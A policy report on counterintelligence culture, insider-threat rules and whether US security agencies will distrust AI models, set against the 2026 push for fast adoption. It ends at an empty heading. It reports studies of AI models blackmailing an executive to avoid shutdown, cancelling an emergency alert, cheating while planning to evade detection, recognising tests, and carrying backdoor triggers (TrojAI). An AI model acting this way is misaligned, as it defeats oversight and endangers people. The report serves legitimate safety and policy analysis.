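# Counterintelligence culture as a restraint on trusting AI models

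## Counterintelligence, insider threats and the claim about AI

Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping spies, leaks and betrayal, including betrayal by an organisation's own people. Intelligence services, armed forces and the companies that build their weapons all do it. Through long practice, these organisations have come to treat trust in their staff as something they grant in part, check repeatedly and may withdraw, a habit often called counterintelligence culture. The same organisations, above all in the United States, now run AI models on their own networks, and some of these models have access to secrets. Some writers on AI hope that the habit will extend to these models, and that security agencies will be slower than civilian users to trust a machine whose reasoning nobody can read.

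The American legal definition of counterintelligence is narrower than the everyday one, covering efforts to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt or protect against espionage", sabotage and assassination on behalf of foreign powers or terrorists. An employee who leaks documents to a newspaper out of conscience serves no foreign power and so falls outside this definition. In practice, the same offices handle both kinds of case. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates counterintelligence across the US government, also leads on staff vetting and insider risk. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's web page *Counterintelligence and Insider Threat* likewise presents the two as parts of one mission.

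### How a security agency manages trust

Vetting means checking a person before granting access, and again afterwards. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes the American system. An agency or contractor sponsors the applicant, who fills in a long questionnaire. Officials run credit, identity and criminal-record checks. An investigator then verifies the answers and, if the post requires it, interviews the applicant and people who know them. Finally, an adjudicator weighs the file against government-wide guidelines. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological examination. The clearance is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm a disclosure could do. It is a judgement about risk, and Walsh and colleagues point out that one agency may accept an issue that another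 would not.

The security clearance system is large and its records are poor. More than a hundred departments and agencies take part, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The auditors checked 305 of the statistics that the Director of National Intelligence's office uses to oversee the process and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. Their sample of seven agencies was not random, but those agencies account for more than 90 per cent of clearance holders.

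A security clearance alone does not give a person access to classified files. Under EO 13526, the 2009 executive order on classified information, a person must have a favourable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Need-to-know is an official's determination that the recipient requires particular information for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance does not entitle an analyst of Korean missiles to see a file about a source in Moscow. However, an agency head may share secrets with uncleared people when lives are at imminent risk, and historians and former presidents can obtain waivers of the need-to-know requirement.

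Compartmentation divides secrets into separate sets, each open only to a named group. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its glossary as an unranked grouping that controls access "more finely" than classification levels can. Sensitive Compartmented Information is the best-known example. Agencies also run special access programs, which only a few senior officials may create. Unless a statute requires such a program, those officials must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. Compartments do little to stop a determined traitor who has access to one, but they limit what that person can give away.

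Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Aldrich Ames of the CIA spied for Moscow for years while holding valid clearances, and a check at hiring cannot catch people who turn later. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. Those reviews have largely been replaced by continuous vetting, in which computers search records such as travel, debt and arrests and send alerts to security staff, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The report comes from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. In December 2024 David Cattler, then director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, put enrolment at roughly four million clearance holders (Defense One, 2025). Walsh and colleagues write that all federal staff are now enrolled, but the council expects to finish enrolling people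 in "public trust" posts, who handle no secrets, only by the end of 2027. More checking also creates more work, and the backlog of alerts awaiting a proper investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

Intelligence agencies carry out a damage assessment when someone has betrayed the organisation or may have done so. Under *Damage Assessments*, a directive for the US intelligence community, suspicion of a disclosure that could harm national security is enough to start one. The assessors must establish what information got out, including sources and methods, how it happened and for how long, whether a foreign service was involved, and which weaknesses in security or personnel management made it possible. They also estimate what further harm may follow. They need good records of who opened which file to do this work.

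### From the Manning disclosures to the minimum standards

In 2010 WikiLeaks published a mass of classified American documents copied by Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq who had authorised access to them. The White House formed a committee to review the handling of secrets. *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*, a White House fact sheet from 2011, lists the first changes: fewer people allowed to use removable media, stricter checks on who was logging in, access based on a user's role, and plans for better auditing. The committee also wanted to preserve the gains in information-sharing that agencies had made since the attacks of September 2001. Those gains had given more people access to more documents, so the aims of sharing information and protecting it conflicted from the start.

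President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* on 7 October 2011. It required every agency that used classified networks to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats. It also set up an Insider Threat Task Force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave the task force a year to write binding minimum standards. The President issued the standards on 21 November 2012, about six weeks late.

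Under the *National Insider Threat Policy* (2012) and its minimum standards, each agency names a senior official responsible for its insider-threat programme. Cleared employees get training within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Agencies must be able to monitor what users do on all classified networks, and employees sign an agreement acknowledging that the results could be used against them. Insider-threat staff may combine the network data with polygraph reports, travel records, foreign-contact reports, payroll files and disciplinary files. Agencies pool these records because a single oddity, such as a burst of late-night printing, means little until someone connects it to another, such as a sudden debt. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) gives the number of standards as 26 and draws on assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies.

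The policy's definitions matter most for AI. An insider is "any person with authorized access" to a US government resource, such as information, equipment or networks. An insider threat is the danger that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to the country's security. The definition applies regardless of intent, so it covers a clerk who falls for a forged email as well as a spy. *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a training aid from DISA, the Pentagon's information systems agency, warns that unwitting insiders can do as much damage as deliberate ones.

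A definition like that could cover a system without motives if it did not use the word "person". *Full Operating Capability*, a one-page standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), calls insider-threat work "a human-centric endeavor". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the safety laboratory Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue that most of the rules are limited to people in this way and so may miss AI models altogether. Writers on AI use "insider" more broadly, for any person or system with authorised access that could be misused, and this report does the same from here on. Official guidance has begun to cover AI. In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added advice on AI, remote work and risk detection to its insider-threat guide, according to Mascellino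 (2026), in *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*.

### AI agents, opacity and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI model that someone has given tools, access and some freedom to act on a task. The same model that answers questions as a chatbot can, as an agent, search a database, read the results, write a file and send a message, choosing each step based on the last. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and that the Pentagon lets agents built by its own staff work on its most sensitive unclassified data. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that within a couple of years AI "co-workers" would help analysts draft key judgements.

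An AI model is opaque if nobody can reliably read its reasons for acting from its design, its internals or its answers. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can inspect. Developers train a language model by adjusting huge numbers of numerical weights until its output improves, and the finished weights contain no legible statement of what the model will do or why. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, but in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) warns that this reasoning may differ from the process that produced the answer. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, cites a technique from the AI company Anthropic that turns part of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one case a model cheated on a training task, and the translation showed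 it considering how to avoid detection. The translation is only partial, but it shows that opacity is a matter of degree.

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. An Anthropic experiment from June 2025 recurs in this literature. Researchers gave the company's model Claude control of a fictional firm's email account, where it found that an executive meant to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. Anthropic tried similar set-ups on 16 leading models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. The scenarios were built to provoke this, and Pistillo and colleagues concede that such results do not show how a model will behave in ordinary use. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting a blackmail rate close to zero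 for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers disagree about which AI failures count as insider threats. Pistillo and colleagues include plain mistakes, such as a model putting secret text in the wrong place, and the word "unwittingly" in the 2012 definition supports this. Graves takes a narrower view, classing a false answer as an accuracy problem and a software hole as a cybersecurity problem. For Graves, the counterintelligence problem starts when a system has trusted access and some discretion, and can influence what the institution believes while its own workings are hard to inspect. The choice affects staffing, because the broader view would make the insider-threat office responsible for nearly every AI error in a secret setting, while Graves's would leave most of them to engineers.

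### The argument in four premises

The hopeful argument about security agencies can be set out in four premises, each of which could fail even if those before it hold.

1. Security agencies have a habit of checked trust. The rules on vetting, need-to-know and monitoring are good evidence of this, although the auditors' findings are a reminder that a rule and a habit can differ.
2. The habit carries over from people to models. For that to happen, staff have to see an AI agent as something like a colleague with access. If they see it as equipment, they may approve it once, at purchase, and stop asking.
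3. It takes hold sooner in security agencies than among civilian users. This is a comparison, so wariness among intelligence analysts proves little if nurses and bank clerks are just as wary.
4. It changes what is fielded. The people with the doubts must have some influence over the people who decide what to buy and switch on.

No known text argues all four parts of the argument. It is a reconstruction from authors who defend parts of it, including Graves, and Pistillo and colleagues. These two works mostly urge agencies to extend their habits to AI, rather than predicting that they will. If anything, this suggests that agencies had not got far in doing so by mid-2026.

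The fourth premise also needs a distinction between restraint on trust and restraint on deployment. Restraint on trust means limiting what a model may see, do or decide, or how far people believe its output. Restraint on deployment means not fielding the model, or withdrawing it. Intelligence services are used to restraining trust without restraining deployment, because they work with sources they do not trust. An officer may keep meeting an informant who is known to embellish, check every report against other evidence, and tell the informant nothing of value. Personnel offices do something similar with new staff. The Performance Accountability Council estimates, from incomplete returns, that about 80 per cent of workers undergoing vetting can start before the final decision on them. Graves assumes that AI will be treated the same way, writing that an analyst's AI-drafted morning briefing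 "will arrive either way".

Evidence about restraint in trusting AI therefore cannot replace evidence about restraint in deploying it, or vice versa. A survey in which analysts say they double-check AI output is evidence about trust, while a cancelled contract is evidence about deployment, though the agency may have cancelled it over price. An agency could even confine an AI agent to a single compartment, log everything it does, and still give it to every analyst cleared for that compartment.

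## The case that security agencies will distrust AI sooner than civilians

The hopeful argument is that an AI agent on a classified network is much like a cleared officer. Both have access that outsiders lack, some freedom in how to use it, and inner workings that their supervisors can inspect only in part. Security agencies have spent decades learning, often from disasters, how to manage this risk in people, while a hospital or an insurer that installs the same agent has no such history to draw on. If institutions come to check AI agents as they check trusted staff, security agencies should be the first to do so, because they have been betrayed before and already employ people to do the checking.

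### A model in an insider's position

Graves bases the comparison on past betrayals. Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence, and routine monitoring never exposed him. The FBI identified him only after obtaining evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames passed CIA polygraphs while living far beyond his visible means. Both men understood how their employers checked on staff and could influence what the checks found. Graves expects the same weakness in any assurance method that relies on what a model writes about itself.

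Kim Philby headed the section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that countered Soviet espionage, and later became MI6's chief liaison in Washington, while spying for the Soviets. Besides stealing secrets, he was in a position to influence how British and American officials saw the Soviet Union. An AI agent in an analyst's workflow occupies a similar position. Before the analyst reads anything, the agent has selected some reports and omitted others, ranked the connections between them and decided how to word the uncertainty. An analyst who then checks every sentence of the agent's brief against its source will still not see the reports the agent left out.

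This kind of distortion can happen without a spy. Before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but discounted them because it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. Graves suggests that a model could pick up assumptions from its training data, which includes a great deal of disinformation and doomsday speculation. Testing its answers for accuracy might not reveal the problem, because a brief can mislead by what it includes and omits even if every statement in it is true.

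Pistillo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the official definitions, which they reduce to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security. Access can include a "special understanding" of an organisation. On this point they cite press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses limited-release models to look for exploitable software flaws. A model doing that work has information about where the defences are weak. For the second element, they match behaviour that researchers have provoked in tests to the offences in government guidance. A model that covertly reports its employer to outsiders could be responsible for a leak, and one that copies out its own weights could be responsible for the theft of government property. Secretly widening its own permissions is not on their list of insider offences,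 but it could make any of those offences worse.

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. This is fair for consequences, since a leaked file does the same damage whether a person or a model leaked it. Likelihood is harder to compare, because agencies have decades of cases showing how cleared staff go wrong and very few involving models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models could even be the greater danger, because programmes for detecting human insiders are already running, while the rules were written for persons and may not cover models.

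Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer approach AI from a background in British personnel security. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, they define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They also note that nobody can explain a model's behaviour directly from its code, or a colleague's from their anatomy, and that a hostile state can try to subvert either. Most AI systems cannot yet do much physical harm, but Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones because they can take in more information about how detection works.

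### An officer to watch the models

Graves's main proposal is a new post, the AI counterintelligence officer. The officer would have a clearance, a background in counterintelligence and enough technical knowledge to follow model auditors' findings, and would work for the agency, not the company that supplies the model. Day to day, the officer would check which datasets AI agents had opened and which finished reports they had helped to shape, much as agencies review access records for cleared staff. The officer would also check whether an agent acted differently in high-stakes work than in routine work, and whether its visible answers matched what inspection tools showed of its internal activity. Graves expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations.

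The officer would also recheck each model at intervals, as agencies reinvestigate staff. A model that passed at purchase may need another check because the supplier has changed its training, a laboratory has discovered a new kind of failure, or the agency has moved it to a different mission. If a model turned out to have distorted a series of reports, someone would have to trace which judgements relied on them and which decisions followed. Graves argues that the supplier cannot take on this duty. A company can patch its model, but it cannot recall an intelligence estimate or work out which covert operations the error has put at risk. The agencies also need the laboratories' technical knowledge, so the job depends on cooperation.

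Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models adversarially in conditions that match their actual use, monitor them continuously, block harmful actions, and add controls that would contain a model even if it evaded both testing and monitoring. They also want written rules on which behaviours disqualify a model from access, with procedures for revoking its permissions. Agencies would then keep confirming a model's reliability, whereas now they may decide it only once, at acquisition. Martin and Mercer group such safeguards into "pre-trust" measures, such as screening, and "in-trust" measures, such as monitoring after access, with governance and risk management supporting both.

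None of these authors compares security agencies with civilian organisations, but what they describe gives some support to the inference that agencies will distrust AI sooner. A security agency already employs people whose job is to suspect colleagues, keeps the logs they need, and does not require evidence of a bad motive before it investigates an incident. If a retailer's AI agent behaves oddly, the retailer will probably report a fault to the supplier and consider the matter closed once the supplier has fixed it. An intelligence agency would still need to find out what the agent had led people to believe before the fix. Graves writes that trust, not the pace of adoption, is the binding constraint on AI in national security. If that is right, agencies should hesitate where a retailer would carry on.

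### The blackmail experiment

Graves opens with Anthropic's June 2025 experiment, which Pistillo and colleagues also cite. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in the experiment's scenario involving an executive's affair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In other scenarios, models engaged in corporate espionage. In the most extreme one, a majority of the 16 models cancelled an emergency alert, which led to the executive's death. Instead of this experiment, Martin and Mercer cite research on "scheming", in which models behave deceptively while hiding their objectives.

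Anthropic called that last set-up "extremely contrived" and said the researchers had forced the models to choose between failing at their goal and doing harm, whereas real work usually offers other options. The researchers were struck by how similarly models from competing companies behaved, which suggested a shared cause in how developers train them.

Anthropic later looked for that cause in its own models. Its *Teaching Claude why* attributes the behaviour largely to the first stage of training, on a huge body of text, and reports that later safety training failed to suppress it. That safety training consisted mostly of chat conversations in which the model used no tools, so it did little to change how the model behaved as an agent. Graves reports that Anthropic also suspected Claude had learned a pattern to follow from decades of fiction about machines resisting shutdown.

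Anthropic then changed its training, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has never blackmailed in the test. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of refusing similar temptations, the average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When it rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on quite different material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did equally well with far less data.

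A model may score perfectly on a safety test because it is familiar with the test, much as Hanssen and Ames knew how their employers were checking on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour fell to near zero after training on invented situations much like the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models. Anthropic declined to publish full results for the blackmail test and two similar ones for Haiku 4.5, according to a passage from the model's safety report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had often remarked that it was facing a test, and the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. Graves adds that Anthropic's tool for translating internal activity into words suggested that two later models also suspected a test more often than their answers showed.

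*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since reported other failures. In simulations designed to elicit such behaviour, models from several developers covertly altered code, helped users commit fraud and coached people to disclose confidential information. The blackmail result no longer describes current Claude models, but controlled tests still support the wider finding that a model with access and a goal may act against its operator's wishes.

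### Early caution inside the agencies

Part of the American intelligence community was suspicious of AI models years before ChatGPT's release. In February 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, presented a programme on sabotaged models to possible contractors. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the programme's web page, describes an attacker who interferes with a model's training so that it works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. For instance, the attacker could train a system for distinguishing soldiers from civilians to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary testing would probably miss this because the attacker chooses a rare trigger.

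The programme began in 2020 and concentrated on finished models, since many organisations obtain theirs from outside and never see how the supplier trained them. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways of finding a hidden trigger. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but much less effective on large models. The other reconstructs the trigger, which takes far more computing and was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests. The researchers also found that models develop exploitable weaknesses without any attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, so a flaw and sabotage can look alike.

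From 2022 the teams also tried to remove triggers. They could reduce the danger, but could not be certain that a model was clean. Reese and colleagues judge traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They recommend that organisations test models rigorously before using them in critical systems, through a dedicated team or a certification body, and continue to monitor them afterwards.

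TrojAI is the best early evidence for the hopeful argument, because it started from the counterintelligence premise that an enemy might have tampered with a model before it arrived. However, TrojAI was a research programme and did not restrict anyone's use of AI. The suspicion also did not originate with the agencies, since Reese and colleagues credit the programme with helping to turn an "academic curiosity" into a recognised national security concern.

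On 29 September 2023 Lisa Costa, chief technology and innovation officer of the Space Force, the smallest of the American armed services, forbade staff to use generative AI tools on government computers without approval. Her memo cited "data aggregation risks", according to Reuters' *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT over data security risks*. This is a worry that secrets will leak through the model, and has little to do with whether the model itself can be trusted. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* reported that a Pentagon spokesperson also mentioned doubts about the validity and traceability of its answers. In the same memo Costa predicted that the technology would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce". Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief whose own AI product had about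 500 users in the Space Force, objected that a ban would drive people to use chatbots on their personal devices.

The pause did not last. By June 2024 the Air Force's research laboratory had released a chatbot for the Air Force and Space Force, and in February 2025 a Space Force official described how much the service had done to expand its use of AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in '23; Now It's Looking to Automate Ops*. The laboratory's chatbot eventually had 700,000 users. In April 2025 the Army blocked it from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns, according to the magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. That looks like institutional distrust, though the Army also had a competing chatbot.

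Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, advised analysts to treat generative AI as a "crazy drunk friend", first at a conference in September 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *Treat AI as your 'crazy drunk friend,' not like 'peanut butter'* (2023). He was warning them to be suspicious of false answers, though he said a strange answer can still be useful if it jolts an expert into looking at a problem afresh. In May 2024 he told Bajak (2024), in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, that the agency was "all in 100%" on the technology and that there was not much cultural resistance to it. The harder part was building systems that respected the separation of data between compartments. On this account, the restraint came from the agency's rules, while its staff were keen to use AI.

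Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT was released*, quotes John Beieler, who then led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Beieler did not want agencies to deploy a model quickly and discover two or three years later that it held information or behaved in ways they had not anticipated. He said nobody could guarantee that a trained model had forgotten a particular piece of information. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, doubted that any president would accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation. Meanwhile, thousands of analysts across the 18 intelligence agencies were using a CIA chatbot that ran on unclassified and commercial data. The agencies went ahead with deployment but restrained their trust by limiting the data and checking the output.

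### Companies acted earlier

Private employers had restricted chatbots months before the Space Force did. Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees from using ChatGPT* (2023) lists ten that had banned or limited the tool by that May. Verizon blocked it in mid-February, about seven months before Costa's memo, and JPMorgan Chase restricted it later the same month. Samsung banned generative AI in early May, after engineers uploaded internal source code. Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, belongs on the security side of the comparison, but the other nine are mostly banks and technology or telecommunications companies.

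The companies' stated reasons were close to the Space Force's. Verizon feared losing control of customer data and source code, and several banks applied a standard block on outside software. This caution seems to come from having valuable secrets and strict rules about sharing them, and many civilian organisations have both. The bans of 2023 therefore do not support the claim that counterintelligence culture makes an organisation quicker to distrust AI.

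Trust is a more pressing question for an AI agent that can act on a network than for a chatbot, and the signs on agents are more favourable to the argument that security agencies will distrust AI sooner than civilians. The NSA, with cybersecurity agencies in Canada, New Zealand and Britain among others, advises organisations to introduce AI agents in stages, monitor them rigorously and keep humans in oversight. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, complains that US government agencies fail to deploy useful agents because of "a risk-averse culture" and fears about security. A complaint from people who want faster adoption is better evidence of caution than an agency's own description of itself. But this complaint covers the government as a whole, so it doesn't show that security agencies are more cautious than civilian ones.

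### A practice that does not yet exist

Proponents acknowledge that little of this is in place. Graves lists the bodies already working on the subject, including the NSA's AI Security Center, the Pentagon's testing office and NIST. Their work covers whether models behave well in general, whether a system performs to its specification and whether an outsider has broken in. None fully addresses the counterintelligence question of whether a system with trusted access still deserves that access. The AI counterintelligence officer Graves describes is hypothetical, and she leaves open whether agencies will develop the habits and tools to challenge what an AI agent writes.

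*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's professional journal, similarly advises officers who use AI to plan secret meetings neither to ignore such tools nor to trust them entirely. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, stresses that he is writing about what officers should do and makes few claims about what they do now.

Martin and Mercer concede that few security practitioners think about AI and few AI experts think about insider risk. They know of few public cases and give only one, a robot that "kidnapped" 12 other robots. They also describe personnel security as an underdeveloped field, with little solid evidence for many of its customs. An agency that applied its habits to AI would be using methods whose success with people is uncertain.

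Pistillo and colleagues found in 2026 that insider-risk programmes had "yet to adapt" to AI, though models were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The agencies had given the models access before setting up any programme to treat them as insiders.

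## The case for fielding AI fast, and the orders that carry it out

The officials who put AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks had reasons to hurry. In 2026 the Secretary of Defense, the President and the director of the CIA all argued that moving slowly was more dangerous than moving fast. The Secretary and the President also issued orders with deadlines. Anyone in a security agency who doubts a model now has to argue against instructions from the top. This matters for the fourth premise of the hopeful argument, that doubts change what agencies field.

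### Why officials want speed

The fullest statement of the case is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued it on 9 January, described military AI as a race that will last "for the foreseeable future". He concluded that "speed wins", because the side that learns faster can update its systems before the enemy adapts. He argued that the United States starts with more computing power and private capital than its rivals, and with two decades of combat data, but would waste this lead if staff could not access the data or had to use models that were months or years old.

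Hegseth then asked the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. If he meant it as AI researchers do, he was telling commanders to field models that might be misaligned. The Pentagon also uses the word to mean agreement between offices, which would fit the surrounding sentences about cycle times and adoption rates. Either way, staff could fairly conclude that an unresolved doubt is no reason to wait.

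One argument for fielding AI fast is that rivals will field it whatever the United States does. President Trump made this argument in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order to the military and intelligence agencies that he signed on 5 June. He wrote that while earlier administrations slowed adoption, competitors went on deploying AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) links the order to a growing view in the White House that security agencies are adopting AI too slowly while rivals such as China work on their own versions. Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reports that in September the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral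 disarmament is the wrong approach".

If Beijing would press ahead anyway, an American pause would give up the lead and might make nobody safer. This is a good argument against ending the Pentagon's use of AI, but a weaker one against two more months of testing, because a rival in a close race also has more to gain from stealing or sabotaging American models. In April, according to Government Executive, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means querying a model repeatedly to build another that imitates it. So much interest from China in American models is a reason to do more counterintelligence work on them.

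Officials also argue that delay leads to deaths. Trump wrote that AI can protect troops and make operations more precise, which would spare civilians. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said that the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Ratcliffe has a point, since analysts without AI also miss warnings, as Israel's did in 1973. However, the public evidence for the benefits of the Pentagon's most widely used AI platform is about time saved on office work. In an announcement, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) credits the platform with cutting many tasks from months to days, but the only application it describes in detail is a search tool for some 50,000 defence policy documents.

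The last part of the case is that earlier caution was mostly bureaucracy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blames the previous President's AI memorandum for burdening adoption with "ideological mandates" and leaving troops dependent on single suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a more practical account in June at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He said staff had not known where to find AI tools or what they could use them for. "The rules were unclear, so we just blew through that," he said, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Unclear rules are a real obstacle, but clarifying them would also have removed it.

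Since October the Pentagon has applied the same reasoning to secrecy, launching a pilot programme in which AI will help to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information. In the launch memo, the department blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that it describes as a danger to its mission, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. Cleared officials have long decided what is secret, so the case for speed has now prevailed in an area that belongs to counterintelligence.

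### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth built the Department of War strategy around seven "pace-setting projects" meant to show the rest of the department how fast it should move. One develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil is meant to give three million staff leading commercial models at every classification level, and a companion project is for writing the playbook for AI agents in office work. The other three cover new tactics, simulation and deterrence.

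Each project has one accountable leader, who must show progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration with real users within six months, by early July. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the same pattern. The digital and AI office ranks all the projects by speed and impact and sends the results to the same officials each month.

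The Under Secretary oversees a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wanted obstacles cleared in data sharing, security authorisations, testing, certification and contracting, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". An office that refuses the digital and AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, and the Under Secretary can then resolve the matter or refer it to the Deputy Secretary.

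Hegseth also set a target of getting new models to staff within 30 days of their public release. The department is to treat a supplier's ability to meet this target as a primary criterion when it buys. This pace is hard to reconcile with the rigorous testing that IARPA's researchers recommended. It also affects rechecking, because while an employee reinvestigated after five years is still the same person, an agency that updates its models monthly may have replaced a model by the time it finishes testing it.

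### Memorandum 11, clause by clause

Hegseth's strategy binds only the Pentagon, but Trump's memorandum extends the policy to the intelligence agencies and every other body with a national security role. Its adoption clause requires them to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official could still defend a barrier, but would have to argue that it is necessary. Broad availability is also hard to reconcile with the need-to-know principle.

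The procurement clause goes further, giving the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence arms 120 days to update their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the best models from several suppliers. The stated aim is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. On this view, a security agency that adopts a model later than civilians do has a fault to correct, whereas in the hopeful argument the same lag is a sign of healthy suspicion.

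A governance clause has a similar effect. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget and the committee that sets security policy for classified systems 90 days to write rules for AI use in national security. He asked them to keep these as consistent as appropriate with the rules for ordinary government systems, though security agencies can still add stricter controls.

The memorandum also "rescinds and replaces" President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The earlier memorandum's title, as given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, combined harnessing AI for national security with fostering its "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness", and the text called for safeguards on the government's own use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governance first to adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center,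 a civil liberties group, goes further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

The assurance clause, by contrast, requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it for security and function. Under the definitions, a robust system keeps performing outside the conditions it was built for, and people can monitor and correct a controllable one. Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment.

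The definition of AI incident response is narrower. It covers degraded performance and lost or spilled data, whether intentional or not, with technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks as examples. A model that works as built, isn't attacked and still acts against its user's wishes fits neither example well. The accountability clause doesn't fill this gap, because it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties, privacy and the ban on ideological bias, but makes no one responsible for a model that misleads its users.

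Trump set 90-day deadlines that fell on 3 September and 120-day deadlines that fell on 3 October. The most visible product due at 90 days was an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision could compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. For most of the other products, the lack of a public document is weak evidence that the work is unfinished. One is a classified annex, officials outside the drafting agencies must review the assurance strategy and the new testing methods before publication, and procurement could speed up without any public document.

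Standard testing methods were due on the same day as the faster buying procedures, five months after the Pentagon announced its agreements to put commercial models on classified networks.

### How far adoption has gone

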